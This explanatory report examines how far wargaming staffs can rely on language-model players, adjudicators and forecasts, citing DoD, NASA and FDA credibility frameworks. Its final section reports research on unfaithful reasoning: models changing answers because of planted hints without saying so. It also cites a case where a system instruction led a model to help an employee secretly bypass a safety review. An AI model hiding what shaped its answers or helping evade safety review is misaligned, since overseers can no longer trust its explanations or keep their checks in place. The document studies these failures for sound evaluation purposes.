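# Judging the credibility of AI outputs in professional wargaming

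## Wargames, AI outputs and what credibility means

A wargame is a representation of conflict, without real forces, in which players' decisions shape events and events shape later decisions. Armed forces, intelligence services and research institutes use wargames to train officers, look for weak points in plans and think through crises that have not happened. The practice is about two centuries old. In the 1820s, early Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had turned to their own judgment because the rules were too slow (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*).

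Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used in wargaming. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames, reports that military organisations have begun to use the models in open-ended games, where both actions and outcomes are described in ordinary language. In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held an experiment that used AI in all aspects of a game at once, which it describes in *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Advocates writing in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, point out that human players bring biases that are hard to measure, and that even a well-funded programme of human games could not run enough experiments to control for them. Part of the models' appeal is that they can play the same game a thousand times, but that does not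 settle whether the results are credible.

### How a professional game runs

Suppose that Red, a coastal state, has declared a blockade of an island that Blue supplies. Blue's government is considering sending three merchant ships and a frigate through the blockade, and it asks a wargaming staff how Red would respond. The staff forms three groups: a Blue cell that plays the friendly side, a Red cell that plays the adversary, and a White cell that runs the game and rules on results.

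*Tom Mouat Wargaming lecture* (Mouat, 2025) sets out the standard layout for a closed game, in which Red and Blue sit in separate rooms and an umpire keeps the master map. Each side sends its orders to the umpire and receives reports back. Blue might order a convoy to sail at dawn by the northern channel while Red, without seeing that order, sends patrol boats to both channels. The White cell compares the two sets of orders, decides what happened and tells each side only what its own forces could have observed. That completes one move, which may represent an hour or a month, and the players then decide again. In an open game, everyone sees all the forces and knows all the rules. Most games fall between the two.

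Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves, and wargamers distinguish its forms by how much freedom the umpire has. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpires use their professional judgment. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead umpire modify or overrule them. The form used affects what analysts can conclude from the game. Rubel (2006), then chair of the wargaming department at the U.S. Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that an analyst can work backwards from the outcome of a rigid game to its causes if the rules represent reality well. In a free game, the umpires may have steered events towards a situation the sponsor wanted to examine. Such a game can expose defects in a plan, but Rubel holds that it cannot show who would win.

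After the last move, players explain their decisions in a debrief, and the analysis follows. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the debrief is essential because much of a game's value lies in the reasoning behind the decisions, especially when the staff plays the game only once or twice.

Panda and Reddie divide games into those used to teach and those used to answer a question. Teaching games often follow strict rules and a timetable, and an unrealistic Red is acceptable if the students still learn to plan. Games used to answer a question either explore a new problem or are played many times so that staffs can draw inferences. An exploratory convoy game succeeds if it reveals one Red response that Blue had overlooked. Much more about a repeated game has to be right before a staff can tell its government that Red usually holds fire.

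### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Its developers train a network on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until the network gives high probability to the words that come next. They then train it further to favour answers that people or automatic graders rate well. When someone uses the model, the program computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats.

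The draw is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. If "board" has a probability of 0.6 at the decisive point in Red's orders and "fire" has 0.2, some runs will produce "board" and others "fire", and the rest of the text will follow from that word. Operators can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at the lowest setting, some variation may remain, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

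Epstein measured this variation for AI adjudicators in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Players in nine scripted games had attempted 378 actions, and a die roll against a target number decided each one. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and had the same model rule on the same attempts a second time. Between 3 and 6 per cent of outcomes changed when the model could only adjust a target taken from a rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when it set the target alone. Epstein stresses that the experiment does not show which rulings were right, so the lower figure is evidence only that the model ruled more consistently.

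The models are also opaque. An engineer can print all the numbers in a model but cannot turn them into the reasons an analyst wants, such as that Red holds fire because it fears a third country will enter the war. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on the automated checking of military plans, notes that traditional simulations with hand-written rules are easier to inspect and reproduce. If Red's boats turn back in such a simulation, an analyst can find the rule that made them do so.

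### Five kinds of output

An AI output in a wargame may be any of five kinds, and an error means something different in each, although analysts speak of "the AI's answer" as if there were only one kind.

The first is a player move, such as the order "stop and board the lead ship". It comes from an AI player, a language model instructed to make the decisions of one side or one person. Some systems already have such players. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming in War Games* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes games in which people play alongside or against simulated personas. An order can be impossible, if Red has no boats within reach, or unrepresentative, if the real Red would not give it, but it cannot be false in the way that a statement can. Showing that an order is unrepresentative is much harder than showing that it is impossible. A foolish order is not automatically an error, since real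 governments blunder too.

An adjudication is wrong if it breaks the game's rules or, where the rules don't cover the case, if its result is physically or militarily implausible. For example, a ruling that patrol boats crossed 200 nautical miles in an hour is plainly wrong. Many rulings have no single correct answer, but they affect everything that follows in the game. Epstein cites the wargame researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator the dominant player for that reason. The use of language models for adjudication is spreading. A few seminars at the U.S. Army War College tried them in the 2026 academic year to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

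Scenario text is meant to be fiction, so invented details are not errors. Its errors are contradictions (the frigate is in port on page two and at sea on page three), false statements about real things, such as a missile's range, and slant. A background paper that dwells on Red's past humiliations makes a violent response look natural before the players make their first move, even if no sentence in it is false.

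Reviewers can check a summary of a game against the record of play, which is close to an answer key. This takes patience but little theory. The summary is wrong if it reports an event that did not occur, attributes Red's argument to Blue, or leaves out an objection that half the participants raised.

The last type of output is the explicit forecast, a statement about the real world such as "there is a 20 per cent chance that Red fires on the convoy". Forecasts are wrong in the ordinary sense if their probabilities do not match how often such events happen.

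Much confusion comes from unknowingly treating a player's move as a forecast. If an AI playing Red boards the lead ship in seven runs out of ten, that result describes how a particular model behaves under particular instructions. Writing "Red will probably board" adds the claim that the model, under those instructions, behaves like Red's government. Panda and Reddie reject that inference outright for how humans conduct nuclear crises. Whether or not they are right, the inference needs its own evidence, which more runs do not supply.

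### What sort of knowledge a game gives

Wargamers faced this question long before they had language models. Rubel counts a belief as valid knowledge if it corresponds to the environment well enough to help solve a problem. Someone with valid knowledge about a coming conflict can choose better than by chance, and to that extent the knowledge is predictive. But even the right decision may fail, because countless small accidents lie outside any commander's control. Rubel concludes that a game can never truly predict. The knowledge it produces is conditional on what the designers put in and left out, and someone must use judgment to apply it. He calls this knowledge "indicative" because at best a game indicates what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects.

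The argument depends on a scale of indeterminacy from John Hanley's 1991 dissertation. Indeterminacy here means whatever the analyst does not know about the starting conditions of a problem or the effects of acting on it.

| Hanley's kind | What the analyst lacks | Example from the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| No indeterminacy | Nothing that matters; a calculation settles it | At 12 knots the ships need five hours to cross 60 nautical miles of patrolled water |
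| Statistical | The starting state, though its probabilities are available | Whether a Red submarine lies in the channel |
| Stochastic | The result of a process with estimable odds | Whether a missile, once in flight, hits the frigate |
| Strategic | The choices of independent opponents | Which channel Red guards while Blue is choosing one |
| Structural | An adequate description of the problem itself | What Red's leaders would find humiliating, and which of them would decide |

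Hanley regards wargaming as a loosely structured tool for loosely structured problems, mainly those in the bottom row. A forecast that Red will not open fire also belongs in that row, though it involves some strategic indeterminacy too. The forecast may draw on the upper rows (a missile's range limits what Red can do), but that doesn't make it as certain as they are. This is easy to forget with a language model, because it writes as fluently about the mind of Red's president as about sailing times.

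Rubel does allow for firmer findings. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than expect it to arrive. This was also true outside the game, and anyone could look it up. AI outputs can be checked in the same way. If a model playing Red produces the objection that Blue's plan includes no fuel for the return voyage, a staff officer can check the fuel tables, and then it hardly matters how the model produced it. Outputs that can't be checked like this are harder to judge.

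### Game artifacts

Some game results are worse than conditional because they come from a defect in the simulation that corrupts the link between cause and effect. Rubel calls such a defect a "game artifact". For example, an umpire might look up an engagement in the wrong weapons table, and every later decision would build on the mistake. Or a display fault might show a Red unit far from its true position, and Blue would react to the false position. The display fault counts as fog of war only if the designers meant to include such faults.

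Players cause artifacts too. They tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because no lives are at stake and they don't have to plan for anything after the last move. Rubel saw one group's aggression affect the rest of the game in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. A small cell of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made fast, aggressive decisions. This allowed the commanders below it to strike first, and they won a crushing victory. The post-game judgment was that fast, networked command had produced the victory. Rubel thought the unrealistic leadership cell made that conclusion worthless.

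An AI game can inherit all of these problems and add some of its own. The instructions may mention that the game ends at move six. The list of forces may contain an error that the model carries through every turn. The training text may also skew the model's choices. Panda and Reddie observe that published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about de-escalation. They consider this a plausible reason why models escalate in simulated crises, but concede that nobody can be sure how a model weighs such material. If they are right, an AI Red's decision to fire on the convoy may reflect that literature more than how Red would behave. Repeating the game does not help, because each run under the same faulty conditions reproduces the fault.

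Analysts can also use the word "artifact" as an excuse to discard an output they don't like. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet gamed its own plan, and the umpires restored a carrier that American bombers had sunk in play. Rubel defends this ruling, which historians often cite as self-deception, because the loss came from a very improbable die roll for a kind of bomber that rarely hit ships. He instead criticizes how the staff handled a question raised in the same game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking the island. The staff seems to have ignored the question, and did not even extend its searches in the direction of such an ambush. An analyst who discards an output as an artifact should therefore be able to name the defect that produced it.

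### The Turing Institute's question and one reply

In June 2023 Knack and Powell published a review of AI in wargaming for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute in London. One of their four key recommendations was to commission research on the epistemology of wargaming, meaning what a game can teach and how anyone would know. They wanted AI tools that would "augment rather than add uncertainty to the validity of wargame outputs", and thought designers could not build them without a better understanding of what makes a game effective and how people make decisions in it. For strategic games, they also called for research on the measurable factors that affect outcomes and the values that decision-makers apply.

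In *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, Ellison and Shepherd (2025) reply directly to the recommendation. They treat a wargame as a thought experiment in which players combine experience, evidence and theory into a working model of the situation and base their decisions on it. These decisions are the main outputs, and a decision gives valid insight if it faithfully reflects the player's mental model. They argue that success is the wrong test because decisions are often tentative and dice may settle the result. Consistency is also a poor test, since the same player may think differently on another day. They admit a serious difficulty, which is that nobody can observe the mental models and two players may reach the same decision from quite different ones.

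They therefore conclude that AI belongs in a supporting role for as long as games exist mainly to assess and improve human decisions. It can make scenario documents more convincing during preparation, capture more data during play and help analysts work out afterwards how the players were thinking. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Ellison (2023) says that AI can help a game elicit the outputs its designers intend but cannot determine which outputs those should be.

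This account is persuasive for games about human judgment but less helpful for an AI Red. Ellison and Shepherd leave artificial players outside their scope, and their standard does not carry over well. Even if an engineer could prove that the order to board the lead ship faithfully expressed some representation inside the model, Blue would still not know whether Red's government shares that representation, which is what Blue asked. Rubel's older standard, correspondence with the environment good enough for the problem at hand, looks like the better starting point for predictions about an adversary, although that correspondence is hard to establish.

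### Credibility without an answer key

Credibility is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on an output for a stated use, so the same output can be more credible for one use than for another. The evidence for the finding that Red would board the lead ship may be enough to justify a boarding drill for the merchant crews but far too little to justify leaving the frigate at home. Formal definitions of model validity, such as the 1979 one that Rubel quotes, also tie accuracy to an intended application.

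Accuracy, unlike credibility, is how closely an output matches the ground truth, the known correct answer. A coin toss that happens to predict Red's response is accurate but deserves no reliance. A carefully supported forecast that an event is 80 per cent likely deserves a good deal of reliance, even though the event will fail to occur one time in five.

How persuasive an output is depends on its presentation, and language models are very good at presentation. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), by a working group of experienced wargamers, hypothesises that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". An obviously bad game does little harm, because nobody acts on it. Similarly, *IFPV* warns that when language models check plans without a link to detailed simulation and numerical measures,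 they may check only whether the text sounds plausible.

Finally, trust is a state of the user, so an admiral may trust a worthless output or distrust a sound one. Even specialists can easily confuse trust with soundness. The working group's own definition of validity included the sponsor's acceptance of the game as valid, though the group called its definitions necessary but insufficient. A sponsor's acceptance is evidence about the game only if the sponsor had some way to detect a bad one.

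This matters more because analysts often cannot wait and score the predictions. Each decision in a crisis has several options, and analysts see only what follows from the one chosen. If Blue keeps the convoy in port, which it may do because of the prediction, nobody will learn what Red would have done to it at sea. If Blue sends the ships with a frigate, Red's reaction to an unescorted convoy remains unknown. Even the chosen option yields only one observation, which is too little to distinguish a good estimate of 70 per cent from a good estimate of 50. Nuclear strategists lack even that because, as Panda and Reddie note, there have been no nuclear wars between states.

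Analysts can still compare the model with a referent, the body of knowledge about the real thing that they use when ground truth is missing or partial. For the convoy, the referent would include Red's conduct in earlier confrontations at sea, its published doctrine, the range and number of its missiles, intelligence on its leaders and the judgment of people who have spent careers studying them. These sources differ greatly in quality. The missile data may be nearly as good as ground truth, but the earlier confrontations involved other ships, other leaders and perhaps a weaker Red, so an AI player could match every one of them and still be wrong about this convoy.

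## Stating the prediction and the decision it must support

An analyst cannot assess a prediction without knowing what would make it false, and an AI player rarely specifies that. In the invented convoy game, suppose Blue orders the convoy to sail with its frigate. The model playing Red replies with an attack by missile boats and a short explanation: "Red cannot tolerate an armed escort inside the blockade and will respond with decisive force." This explanation reads like a forecast, but someone could call it correct whether the real Red rammed a merchant ship, fired a warning shot, or waited a month and then sank a tanker.

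### From a narrative to a claim

The attack order is only a move in a game. To use it as a prediction, the staff has to write down a claim about the real Red that events could contradict.

| Element | What the explanation leaves open | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whether "Red" includes a captain acting without orders | Any ship, aircraft or shore battery under Red's military command, with or without orders from the capital |
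| Condition | The size of the escort, and whether Blue gives warning | Blue announces the voyage and sends three merchant ships and one frigate into the blockade zone by 30 June |
| Action | "Decisive force" could mean anything from ramming to a missile salvo | Red fires a missile, torpedo or shell at the frigate; warning shots do not count |
| Time limit | Everything | Within 48 hours of the frigate entering the zone |
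| Probability | "Will" suggests near certainty | 65 per cent, the figure the model gives when the staff asks for one |
| Decision | Everything | Whether Blue escorts the convoy or postpones it |

Filling in the table exposes problems that were hard to see in the prose. Blue's sailors are in the same danger whether the order to fire comes from Red's president or from a nervous lieutenant, so the claim has to cover both. But the AI player was playing Red's leadership, so its output is relevant to whether the president would give the order and provides almost no information about whether a lieutenant would.

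The condition matters too, because the claim no longer applies if Blue keeps the ships in port. The staff should also record where the 65 per cent came from. A figure the model generates when prompted for one differs from the share of runs in which it opens fire, and neither is yet a calibrated probability.

This work takes time, and sponsors may not see the need for it. UK Strategic Command (2025) published an interview in which a member of its wargaming hub complained that people treat a wargame like Google and warned that "if you have a bad question, you'll get a bad answer".

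### Two uses of the same claim

Suppose first that the staff has two analysts free for a month and must choose what they study. The claim gives the staff a reason to have them study the rules under which Red's missile boats may open fire. If the claim is wrong, Blue loses a month of two people's work but may still learn something useful about the missile boats.

The second use is choosing the convoy plan. Failing to predict an attack can get a frigate's crew killed or start a war, while predicting an attack that Red never intended can leave the island without supplies.

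Stating the decision also shows how accurate the probability has to be. Suppose Blue's government wants to avoid only two outcomes, and regards an attack on the frigate as five times as bad as postponing the convoy. That weighting is a political judgment that no model can supply. If *p* is the probability of an attack, escorting has an expected loss of 5*p* and postponing a loss of 1, so escorting is better only when *p* is below 20 per cent. A forecast of 65 per cent leads to the right choice even if the true value is 40, but a forecast of 25 per cent leads to the wrong one if the true value is 15. The staff therefore needs good evidence that the probability exceeds 20 per cent, not that it is 65.

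If Blue could also send the merchant ships without an escort, the staff would need a second claim about how Red would treat them. The choice would then depend on the difference between the two claims, so a model that exaggerates Red's aggression in both cases might still rank the plans correctly.

### What the US instruction requires

The US Department of Defense already has rules for deciding when to rely on a model, in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). The instruction took effect in September 2024, replacing a 2009 version, and covers the models, simulations and associated data that support the department's decisions.

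The instruction defines verification as the process of determining that a model accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. It defines validation as the process of determining how accurately the model represents the real world from the perspective of its specific intended use, and accreditation as the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. A model can pass verification and be accredited even though it is inaccurate. For example, if the specification for a simulated missile gives a range of 100 nautical miles and the program uses 100, the model passes verification. If the real missile flies 140, the model is inaccurate, but an official might still accredit it for a study in which every ship stays within 50 miles of the launcher.

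The department defines the referent used in validation as "a codified body of knowledge about something being modeled or simulated". Because the knowledge must be codified, an expert's impression of Red's president would hardly qualify until someone had written it down in a form others could check.

The specific intended use is a detailed statement in three parts: the class of problems the user is addressing, the way the user will apply the model, and the kind of output it will produce. The two uses of the convoy claim need separate statements:

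- For choosing a study topic, the problem is where to send two analysts. The staff would run the AI player a few times and read its reasons, and the output would be a list of possible Red responses without probabilities.
- For choosing the convoy plan, the problem is a choice between operations. The staff would run the AI player many times against each plan, and the output would be the probability that Red fires on the frigate within 48 hours.

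Accrediting the model for the first use would not accredit it for the second. The department also wants the effort to match the importance, risk and impact of using the results, so a staff may check a model lightly when little depends on it.

The minimum record includes who checked the model and data, when they did so, which versions they checked, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data sources and their dates, and the model's limitations. It also includes the person or organisation that made the accreditation decision. For the convoy, the acceptance criteria may be the most useful of these, because a staff that sets them before seeing the results cannot lower them later to fit an answer it likes.

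### An AI Red under these rules

The instruction does not mention AI, but it defines a model broadly, as any physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. An AI Red player seems to fit this definition once the staff reports the player's decisions as evidence of what Red would do, because the staff is then using it to represent Red. If the AI only gives Blue an opponent, it is reasonable to treat it as a player rather than a model and not to accredit it, just as staffs do not accredit the officers in a human Red cell.

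Verification is difficult because there is no full specification. The vendor that trained the language model never described how Red's government makes decisions. The wargaming staff wrote a partial specification in the model's instructions, which might say that Red has twelve missile boats, wants to keep the blockade and cannot see the northern channel at night. A reviewer can check whether the AI player follows these instructions. For example, it fails if it orders thirteen boats to sea. But the prediction depends mostly on how the AI player weighs the blockade against the risk of war, which the specification does not cover.

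The required record of version and data is easier to produce, but only in part. The staff can log the model's name and date, its settings, the persona, the force lists and every document the staff supplied, but it usually cannot list the vendor's training data. The vendor may also replace the model or change its behaviour, sometimes under the same name, and the evidence then describes a model the staff no longer uses.

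Medical regulators also deal with changing software. According to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in August 2025 that lets makers of AI devices get changes approved in advance. The maker must describe the changes, set out a protocol for making them and assess their impact. A wargaming staff could borrow the idea by running a fixed set of test situations on every new version and deciding beforehand how large a shift in Red's behaviour would end the accreditation.

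The hardest requirement to meet is the referent. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) sets out how weapons testers should validate their simulations. They predict a result, run a live test, refine the model, and use the live data to quantify its uncertainty. They may not accredit a simulation until they have verified and validated it for the intended evaluation and for the relevant part of the system's operating range. The manual doesn't govern convoy games, but it shows roughly what full validation takes. Engineers can fire a missile again, but nobody can send a frigate into the blockade twenty times to see how often Red shoots. The few earlier confrontations fall outside the relevant range if none of them involved an escorted convoy.

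Instruction 5000.61 makes the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for representations of non-US forces and capabilities, and gives the military services that role for their own. If Blue were the United States, neither the wargaming staff nor the vendor could declare its own Red valid. This is a sensible protection, since both have an interest in the answer. However, it is unclear whether "forces and capabilities" includes a foreign president's willingness to go to war. Even if it does, the agency's analysts would be judging the model against the same thin referent, so their approval would make the decision official but would not strengthen the evidence.

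### The guidance written for AI

The Department of Defense's main rules for testing AI are in Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. Its December 2024 text excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature. For simulations that support testing, the manual refers the reader back to Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. A staff with an AI Red therefore has one document that doesn't mention AI and another that excludes the kind of AI it is using.

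The manual is still useful as a list of what testers would want. They should have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and they should track changes to the model by version. They should also hold a test set that shares no examples with the training data, that the developers never see, and that includes situations unlike those in training. For an AI Red, this set would consist of crises whose outcomes do not appear in the training text. Such crises are hard to find when that text includes much of the published history of war.

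Later guidance fills the gap only partly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued that February, is advisory. Slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, match the steps of verification, validation and accreditation to the stages of AI development. They say evaluation should go beyond the conditions testers have tried and describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks more generally. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". One such scenario is an escorted convoy through a new blockade. Guidance on Code.mil, a Pentagon software site, explains how to use generative AI to test software but excludes the testing of AI models themselves.

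### Risk-based frameworks from other fields

Engineers and medical regulators have also had to decide how much evidence a model needs, and they start with the decision it will support. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, includes a matrix that combines the consequence of a decision with the model's influence on it.

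| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red cell of the matrix is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement of the standard. For a model in a yellow cell, the programme's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether it should meet them. For a model in a green cell, there is no critical reason to apply the standard. Programmes may adjust the matrix to their own situation.

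The consequence of a wrong study topic is minor because the cost stays within the staff's normal margin. The convoy plan belongs in the catastrophic column, which NASA uses for death or permanent disability. Influence depends on what other information the decision-maker has. It is "controlling" when the decision-maker has only the model, and "moderate" when they also have ample data from similar systems and credible results from another model. A lower rating on NASA's scale requires at least some information about the real system in its real environment. For the convoy, that would mean knowing how Red has reacted to this kind of escort in this blockade.

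Taken literally, the matrix puts the convoy plan in a red cell whenever the AI player has any real part in the choice, even if historians and a second model agree with it. A staff might argue that Red's earlier confrontations count as information about the real system, which would move the plan to yellow. The matrix rates the study topic yellow at worst.

It is less clear whether NASA would apply the standard to a language model. In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) advises that the standard should suit most cases in which AI predicts how a real system will respond. It also suggests that the standard may be less relevant to generative chatbots, and treats generative tools as largely out of scope. An AI Red fits both descriptions, because it predicts a response and is built on a chatbot. The handbook's practical warnings apply either way. Users often cannot examine a commercial model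 or its training data, and even "open" models usually come without the data, which may make evaluation "difficult or impossible". Many commercial tools also learn from what users type into them, so they are unsuitable for information that is not already public. That could rule out a tool for a staff planning a real convoy, however accurate it is.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies similar thinking to drugs. It defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, established by collecting evidence. A company would follow seven steps:

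1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the risk of the model.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA took the main ideas of the first three steps from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. They transfer well to the convoy, where the question of interest is whether Red will fire on the frigate and the context of use might be "one of four sources that inform the choice of plan". The later steps transfer less well because they depend on the available evidence, which for a model of blood flow includes known physical laws and laboratory measurements.

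The guidance does not cover AI for drug discovery, or AI for internal efficiency when it does not affect patient safety or the reliability of studies. Choosing a study topic for the convoy resembles drug discovery in that a poor lead wastes effort, but other people will examine it before anyone's life depends on it. This holds only if they do examine the lead before it enters the convoy plan.

None of this binds a wargaming staff, and the FDA guidance was still a draft in February 2026, according to Davies (2026) in *The FDA*. The agency had issued it for comment in January 2025, marked "Not for Implementation". In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart published joint principles that call for a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, but adoption is voluntary, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026). *The FDA was all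 in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that by July, turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA has also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Which wargaming tasks suit AI

Wargamers have begun to sort their own tasks in a similar way. At Connections UK 2025, a conference for professional wargamers, Ruby Booth of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed rules based on the stakes and on whether people can review the output. In *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming*, Booth (2025) accepts AI for low-stakes work of kinds common in its training data, such as routine messages to participants, map icons and prototypes. When the stakes are moderate, the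 task should be time-consuming and a person should be able to review the result, as with summaries of literature, scenario drafts and critiques of reports.

When the stakes are high, Booth would require robust validation and that no other method be workable. The slide has only three question marks where it should give wargaming examples.

An AI Red cell fails Booth's test. She rates its stakes as moderate but holds that nobody can review its output, and her advice is "Do not Use AI". She recognises that staffs want one because trained Red players are scarce, costly and hard to schedule, but needing these players also forces organisations to train them. Booth further warns that a model built from past material may play an "average" Red that is too predictable. She is more lenient about adjudication and writing findings, which people can review. She still lists both among the applications to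 avoid, because an AI adjudicator may introduce an unknown bias and designers learn by writing up their own games.

Booth also warns that validating AI outputs is a serious challenge in what she calls the complexity-scarcity gap. This gap covers conflicts that are too complex to model easily and have not happened yet, and decision-makers often need help with them. Simple strategic models work when there are two actors, existential stakes and clear thresholds, while statistical methods work when there are many historical examples. The convoy falls in the gap because it has several actors on each side and hardly any precedents.

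Booth's ban is sound for the convoy plan but looks too strict for choosing a study topic, because reviewers can check parts of an output even when they cannot judge the whole. For example, if the AI player attacks the frigate on the grounds that Red's law treats any armed escort as an act of war, an analyst can look up the law. The objection about the average Red still counts against this modest use, though. A staff that takes its study topics from the most typical Red will tend to investigate responses it could have thought of without the model, although the responses it could not have thought of are more dangerous to Blue.

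## What an opaque model's explanations can show

An AI player will give reasons for any order, but the staff may not know whether those reasons had anything to do with it. In the convoy game, the model playing Red gave the armed escort as its reason for attacking. A human officer might have said the same, but the staff does not know whether the escort affected the model's order. Reading the reasons to decide whether an order deserves trust still seems natural, because wargamers question human players in a debrief.

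### Three sources of opacity

An AI wargame can be a black box in three ways, and each one blocks different checks.

| What the staff cannot see | Checks this blocks | Who could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How the model's internal computation led to the order | Tracing the order back to its causes | Nobody yet, though researchers have partial tools |
| The vendor's training data and system instructions | Finding out whether the model has read about a similar crisis, or whether a standing instruction pushes it away from violence | The vendor |
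| The workings of the game software | Telling whether a result came from a player's decision, a rule or a coding error | The owner of the software |

Even without being able to read a model's computation, anyone who can send it a scenario can change a fact in the scenario and see whether the order it gives changes. Most of the useful checks on explanations work this way.

Withheld training data is a separate problem. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested two OLMo models, whose developer has published the training data and code as well as the models. A staff using one of them could search the training text for accounts of blockades, but that would not show why the model opens fire.

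System instructions are text that a vendor or operator places ahead of the user's message, and a single line of them can change a model's behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced one model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". They tested this by removing the line. A wargame staff cannot run the same test if it has no access to the system instructions.

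Game software can hide how a result came about even when the game uses no language model. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College write that some simulations need programmed behaviour for every adversary platform, and that the assumptions are often "hidden deep in code". Suppose the software wrongly lets Red's boats see the northern channel at night, and the AI player attacks a convoy it should never have found. Studying the language model won't reveal the mistake, but a good log might. In Epstein's exercise, the program records the inputs, reasoning and confidence for every ruling. If the adjudicator is itself a language model, though, the logged reasoning may have little to do with how it reached the ruling.

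### Stated reasons and actual causes

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and training tends to favour plausibility because raters can judge how an explanation reads but not how the model reached its answer. If the model writes its order first and its reasons second, it generates the reasons as a likely continuation of a text that already contains the order, so they may not match the computation that produced the order.

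Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model computes the answer partly from it. Young recounts experiments in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Something in the scenario can also influence the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

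### The hint experiments

The standard way to catch such an omission is to add something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with a set of hard reasoning tasks. According to Young, they arranged the correct answers to example questions in a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward what the pattern or authority suggested, but their explanations did not mention either one.

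In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to models that write a chain of thought. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in a setting that rewarded using hints. The model used them more, but mentioned them in under 2 per cent of cases.

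Young then repeated the design on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in four steps:

1. Put 498 multiple-choice questions to each model without a hint and record the answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. For example, the prompt might state that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, or that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option. There were 10,276 of these in 35,856 hinted runs.
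4. Have another model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The judge found that models acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint, from 79 per cent for a stolen answer key to 54 per cent for an expert's opinion and 36 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. The last two are the most worrying for wargaming, because an AI player often sees both its previous moves and the opinions of experts in its briefing.

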